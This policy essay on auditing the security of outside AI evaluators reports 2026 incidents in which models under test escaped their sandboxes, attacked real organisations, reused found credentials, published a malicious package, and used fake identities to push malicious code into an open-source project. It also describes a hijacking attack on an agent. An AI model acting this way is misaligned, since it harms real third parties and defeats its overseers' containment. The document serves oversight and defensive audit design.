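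For most evaluations, the developer should keep the weights but let the evaluator do more with them. A separate copy is most justified when the developer might interfere with the tests, but even then it would usually be safer on a machine run by a neutral host than on one run by the evaluator.

### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, models under evaluation attacked real organisations from systems run by outside testers. The models were running where their developers expected, but could reach systems they should not have had access to. None of the testers' reports describes stolen weights.

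Irregular builds simulated networks for AI models to attack. Its configuration error left some of these networks connected to the real internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta then broke into real systems, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Irregular said the incidents involving the three companies had the same cause, but wouldn't say whether other clients were affected.

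OpenAI (2026) explained on 4 August that its model attacked a real website, and used credentials it found there, because the website had the same name as a fictional target in a test. In another test, a fictional company's instructions told staff to install a software package that didn't exist. Anthropic's Mythos 5 created a malicious package with that name on the real PyPI site, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

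Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found six, in three incidents, that had compromised real organisations. Of the organisations it reached, two hadn't noticed anything, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. An auditor who read a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one of the six.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a different mistake. It deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, models took 19 actions outside the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its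 approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

| | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by design, but open by mistake | On by design |
| What the models were told | That they had no internet access | Which networks to attack, but not how they could use the internet |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, in a review of past runs; Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July | AISI's security team, after an alert about unusual outgoing data |
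| How long it took | Unclear for most cases | Up to three days to notice, then about an hour to contain |
| What changed | Irregular fixed the fault and began work on setup records, evidence sharing and rechecking its test environments | AISI tightened network controls, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests |

General security monitoring alerted AISI by flagging traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Nobody was watching the tests. AISI admitted it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved. Some of its instructions were also wrong, which led the model to treat leaving the permitted networks as necessary to finish the task.

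GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had left in public, so separating the two clients' files wouldn't have kept their models apart. AISI told OpenAI that its model was involved on 3 August, six days after the first alarm. AISI may have needed some of that time to work out which models were involved, but OpenAI would have heard much sooner if a contract had required AISI to call on first suspicion.

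AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made its changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, another British public body. By 1 October it could resume most evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### New guidance on containment

OpenAI responded by promising to review how it works with outside testers. The review would cover how it identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope, decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and handles credentials, monitoring, stopping and notification. The August announcement set no requirements, but evaluators can already use this list to prepare.

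In its May playbook, OpenAI asked evaluators to draw out a model's best performance, with at least one test run through Codex, its coding agent. This is sensible because a weak setup understates the danger. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, raising the limit on how much text the model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%. But better tools and more time also make containment harder, because they give the model more chances to escape the test environment.

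On 16 October, three US agencies, including the standards institute NIST, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that models should reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. Operators should also watch for any way an agent could copy weights or run a model unobserved. They should have a shutdown plan in case the monitoring fails, and check every control before restarting.

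Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The Irregular and AISI incidents support this warning. Irregular's models attacked real systems after being told they were offline, and AISI's prompt had named the networks in scope. An auditor should therefore count an instruction to the model as a safeguard only if the network also enforces it.

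### The audit programme

The scope of an audit should depend on what the model can do during the test. An evaluator that sends written questions and stores the answers needs a fairly short audit of its accounts, keys and transcripts. An evaluator that gives an agent a command line on the evaluator's network needs a live containment test, even if the evaluator never has the model's weights.

| Control | Test | Sign of failure |
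|---|---|---|
| People | Compare everyone who can use the model with the evaluator's current staff list | A former employee or unknown contractor still has access |
| Model keys | Try a test key from a computer outside the approved network | The key works |
| Outgoing connections | From inside the test environment, try websites, package downloads, name lookups and Tor | Anything off the approved list answers |
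| Invented names | Look up every fictional company, web address and package in the test | One is real, or a stranger could register it |
| Credentials | Search the test environment for passwords and keys, and try each one outside it | One works |
| Separation of clients | Look for another developer's accounts, files or tokens, including public ones left by its models | Any of them can be used |
| Monitoring | Have a script contact a harmless forbidden address, then switch off the monitor | Nobody reacts, or the test keeps running |
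| Stopping | Order a stop without warning at night | Some process or outside account stays active |
| Transcripts | Run a dummy test with an unusual phrase in it, then search for the phrase everywhere | It turns up on a laptop or in an unapproved service |
| Past tests | Pick a run from three months ago and ask for its exact setup | The evaluator can't reconstruct it |

The auditor should start with a simple script instead of the model, because a script does only what its author wrote. Once the controls have held against the script, the evaluator can try a real agent, as long as it cannot reach anything critical. The US practices include the same recommendation for using AI to attack test controls.

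A model can escape through an approved connection. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models did so through an unknown flaw in a package proxy, a server that fetches approved software for machines without internet access. The auditor should treat every such service as part of the boundary and check who updates it. Copying the necessary packages into the environment beforehand and removing the proxy is safer still.

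Anthropic's "misunderstanding" with Irregular suggests that the auditor should also ask the developer and the evaluator separately who is responsible for blocking internet access. If each names the other, the auditor has found the problem without any technical testing.

The check on past tests follows a proposal in SC Media's commentary that contracts give customers the right to learn later whether their tests used a faulty setup. For each run, the evaluator would record the software version, network settings, model version and approvals. If it discovered a fault, it could search these records and tell every affected developer. Such a clause would have helped Irregular's customers, because Irregular's postmortem of 14 August didn't give the total number of attacks on real systems, according to The Blaze.

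### Keeping the audit away from the findings

Almost none of these checks require reading the evaluator's findings, so the contract can protect the evaluator's independence, but it has to do so explicitly.

The auditor should be neutral, so the developer's own security team should not audit anything on the evaluator's premises. Both sides can agree on a list of firms and pick one that sells nothing else to either. An evaluator that works for several developers should have a single audit that those developers share. The developer can still test its own accounts and servers, since that reveals nothing about the evaluator beyond what the developer's logs already show.

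The audit criteria should be public and the same for every evaluator with the same kind of access. If OpenAI required background checks for one evaluator's staff and not another's, people would reasonably wonder whether the first had been more critical of OpenAI. New criteria should apply from the next evaluation, unless an attack shows that waiting would be dangerous.

The auditor shouldn't read unpublished findings. The dummy test in the table shows where real transcripts go, and file names, sizes and permissions are usually enough to check the rest. If the auditor has to open a real file, they should do it at the evaluator's office and take no copy. The report to the developer should list which criteria the evaluator met and what it must fix. It shouldn't describe the evaluator's tests or their results, and the evaluator should see a draft first to check that it doesn't.

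A developer must be able to suspend access after a real security failure, even if the evaluator has just found something embarrassing. But the suspension shouldn't shorten the evaluation. If the developer suspends a 20-day evaluation for six days, it should add six days at the end, and it shouldn't describe the evaluation as complete if it releases the model before then. A neutral person should review the suspension within two or three days, and the evaluator should be free to publish the dates of the suspension. If the failure is in the evaluator's own network, moving the work onto the developer's machines is usually better than ending the evaluation.

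Developers currently have more control over publication than over any other part of an evaluator's work. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require its written approval before an evaluator publishes research. They also classify an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, along with any work the evaluator created with the model. OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators have published critical details. But the approval requirement lets OpenAI block publication, even if it has used that power sparingly.

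Later agreements differ in what they let evaluators disclose. After their pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two nonprofits couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Apollo's November agreement is better. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

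A good publication clause would give the developer ten working days to mark confidential facts and let the evaluator publish if the developer doesn't reply. A neutral reader would settle disputes. The evaluator would leave out details that would help someone build a weapon or steal the model, but still publish the conclusion they support.

OpenAI says it never makes an evaluator's payment depend on the outcome, which is the minimum one should expect. An evaluator may still soften a report because it hopes for another contract. Committing to an evaluator for several models, or paying it from a fund shared by several developers, would reduce that pressure. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies, with no uniform rules in place.

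### Whose standards?

Developers still have no settled standard to adopt, as the Frontier Model Forum's report states. The report describes what the Forum's members do or have considered, and lists independent judgement, technical rigour, clear methods, suitable expertise and useful recommendations as marks of a good assessment.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a body of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard for "minimum operating conditions". Under the standard, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The developers' forum recommends the minimum information necessary. The two phrases could describe the same access, because the minimum necessary for a test should also be sufficient for it. But neither specifies who decides how much access a test needs, and a developer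 that decides alone will probably set the level lower than the evaluator would.

A shared standard could settle this by having the evaluator state the claim it wants to test, for example that a model can't weaken its own monitoring, and then list the access the test requires. The developer could object only by naming a specific security risk or offering another way to test the same claim. If they still disagree, the published report should include both positions so readers know what the evaluator was unable to check.

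### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This arrangement is fairly secure. During METR and Redwood's pilot, the researchers were escorted and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, so an auditor would have had little to inspect at METR's and Redwood's own offices.

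This arrangement also gives the developer the most control over the evaluator. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessors' teams. Screening people who will see unreleased models is sensible, and the EU code expects it. But a developer could use an unexplained refusal to keep out a critic. A neutral screening firm should apply published grounds for refusal, such as a current job with a competitor, and tell the evaluator which one applied.

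Rules about who evaluators can talk to need the same care. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio. This may protect trade secrets, but an employee with a safety concern is unlikely to raise it if the company will hear about it first. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Apollo's terms allow it to publish the fact that OpenAI won't confirm something. A confidential route for safety concerns, run by someone outside the company, would protect the employee without opening every project to discussion.

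Short visits limit what even a well-placed evaluator can find. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, Mother Jones reports. They had so much to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A developer that cites security as the reason for a short visit should explain which risk grows with each extra day, because a supervised researcher on a company laptop poses about the same risk in the third week as in the first.

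The remaining risk is that evaluators could reveal secrets they remember, since METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR can assign different people to each company and keep them apart, though a small organisation may not have enough specialists. At a minimum, it should record who has seen which company's secrets, and its researchers should agree to a waiting period before joining a rival developer.

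### Government evaluators

AISI is one of the largest government bodies that test AI models, with about 100 employees and £360 million in public funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. It also works with Britain's national security agencies. The US centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is smaller and was due to receive about $10 million this year.

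Government testing can find faults that a company has missed. Early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer, helped the US centre understand how the system worked. The centre later found two flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

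A company may be unable to audit a government evaluator. The evaluator's staff may work on classified networks, and an agency is unlikely to let a private firm question its employees or read its logs. OpenAI's agreements with the British and American bodies are voluntary, so it could in principle refuse access until it was satisfied, but few companies would want to refuse their own government. According to Semafor's *View*, the White House is asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, under a framework whose details it doesn't plan to publish.

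The independence problem is smaller when the evaluator is a government, since a government doesn't depend on the developer for income. But it depends on the developer for access where testing is voluntary. It may also have its own reasons to keep a finding quiet, such as wanting to use a software flaw that the model discovered.

A developer that can't inspect a government evaluator can still do several things.

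- It can offer queries or a supervised workspace and keep the weights on its own servers.
- It can limit how long its safety filters stay off, and to which accounts this applies.
- It can ask for a written agreement on who may see the results, how soon the agency will report an incident, and when it will delete transcripts.
- It can ask another body to check the agency and share a summary. AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review of its July incident.

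The last of these depends on who does the review. The National Cyber Security Centre has the expertise and probably the clearance to inspect AISI, but it is part of the same government. METR is outside government, but it tests many of the same models and may want to keep working with AISI. Either would be better than no review, as long as the developer knows the reviewer's relationship to AISI and which systems the reviewer was allowed to examine.

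If a government insists on a copy of the weights, the developer can't show that the copy has the same protection as its own. The developer should then exclude that copy from any claim to meet RAND's SL3 or, if the arrangement is secret, explain the exception confidentially to its regulator.
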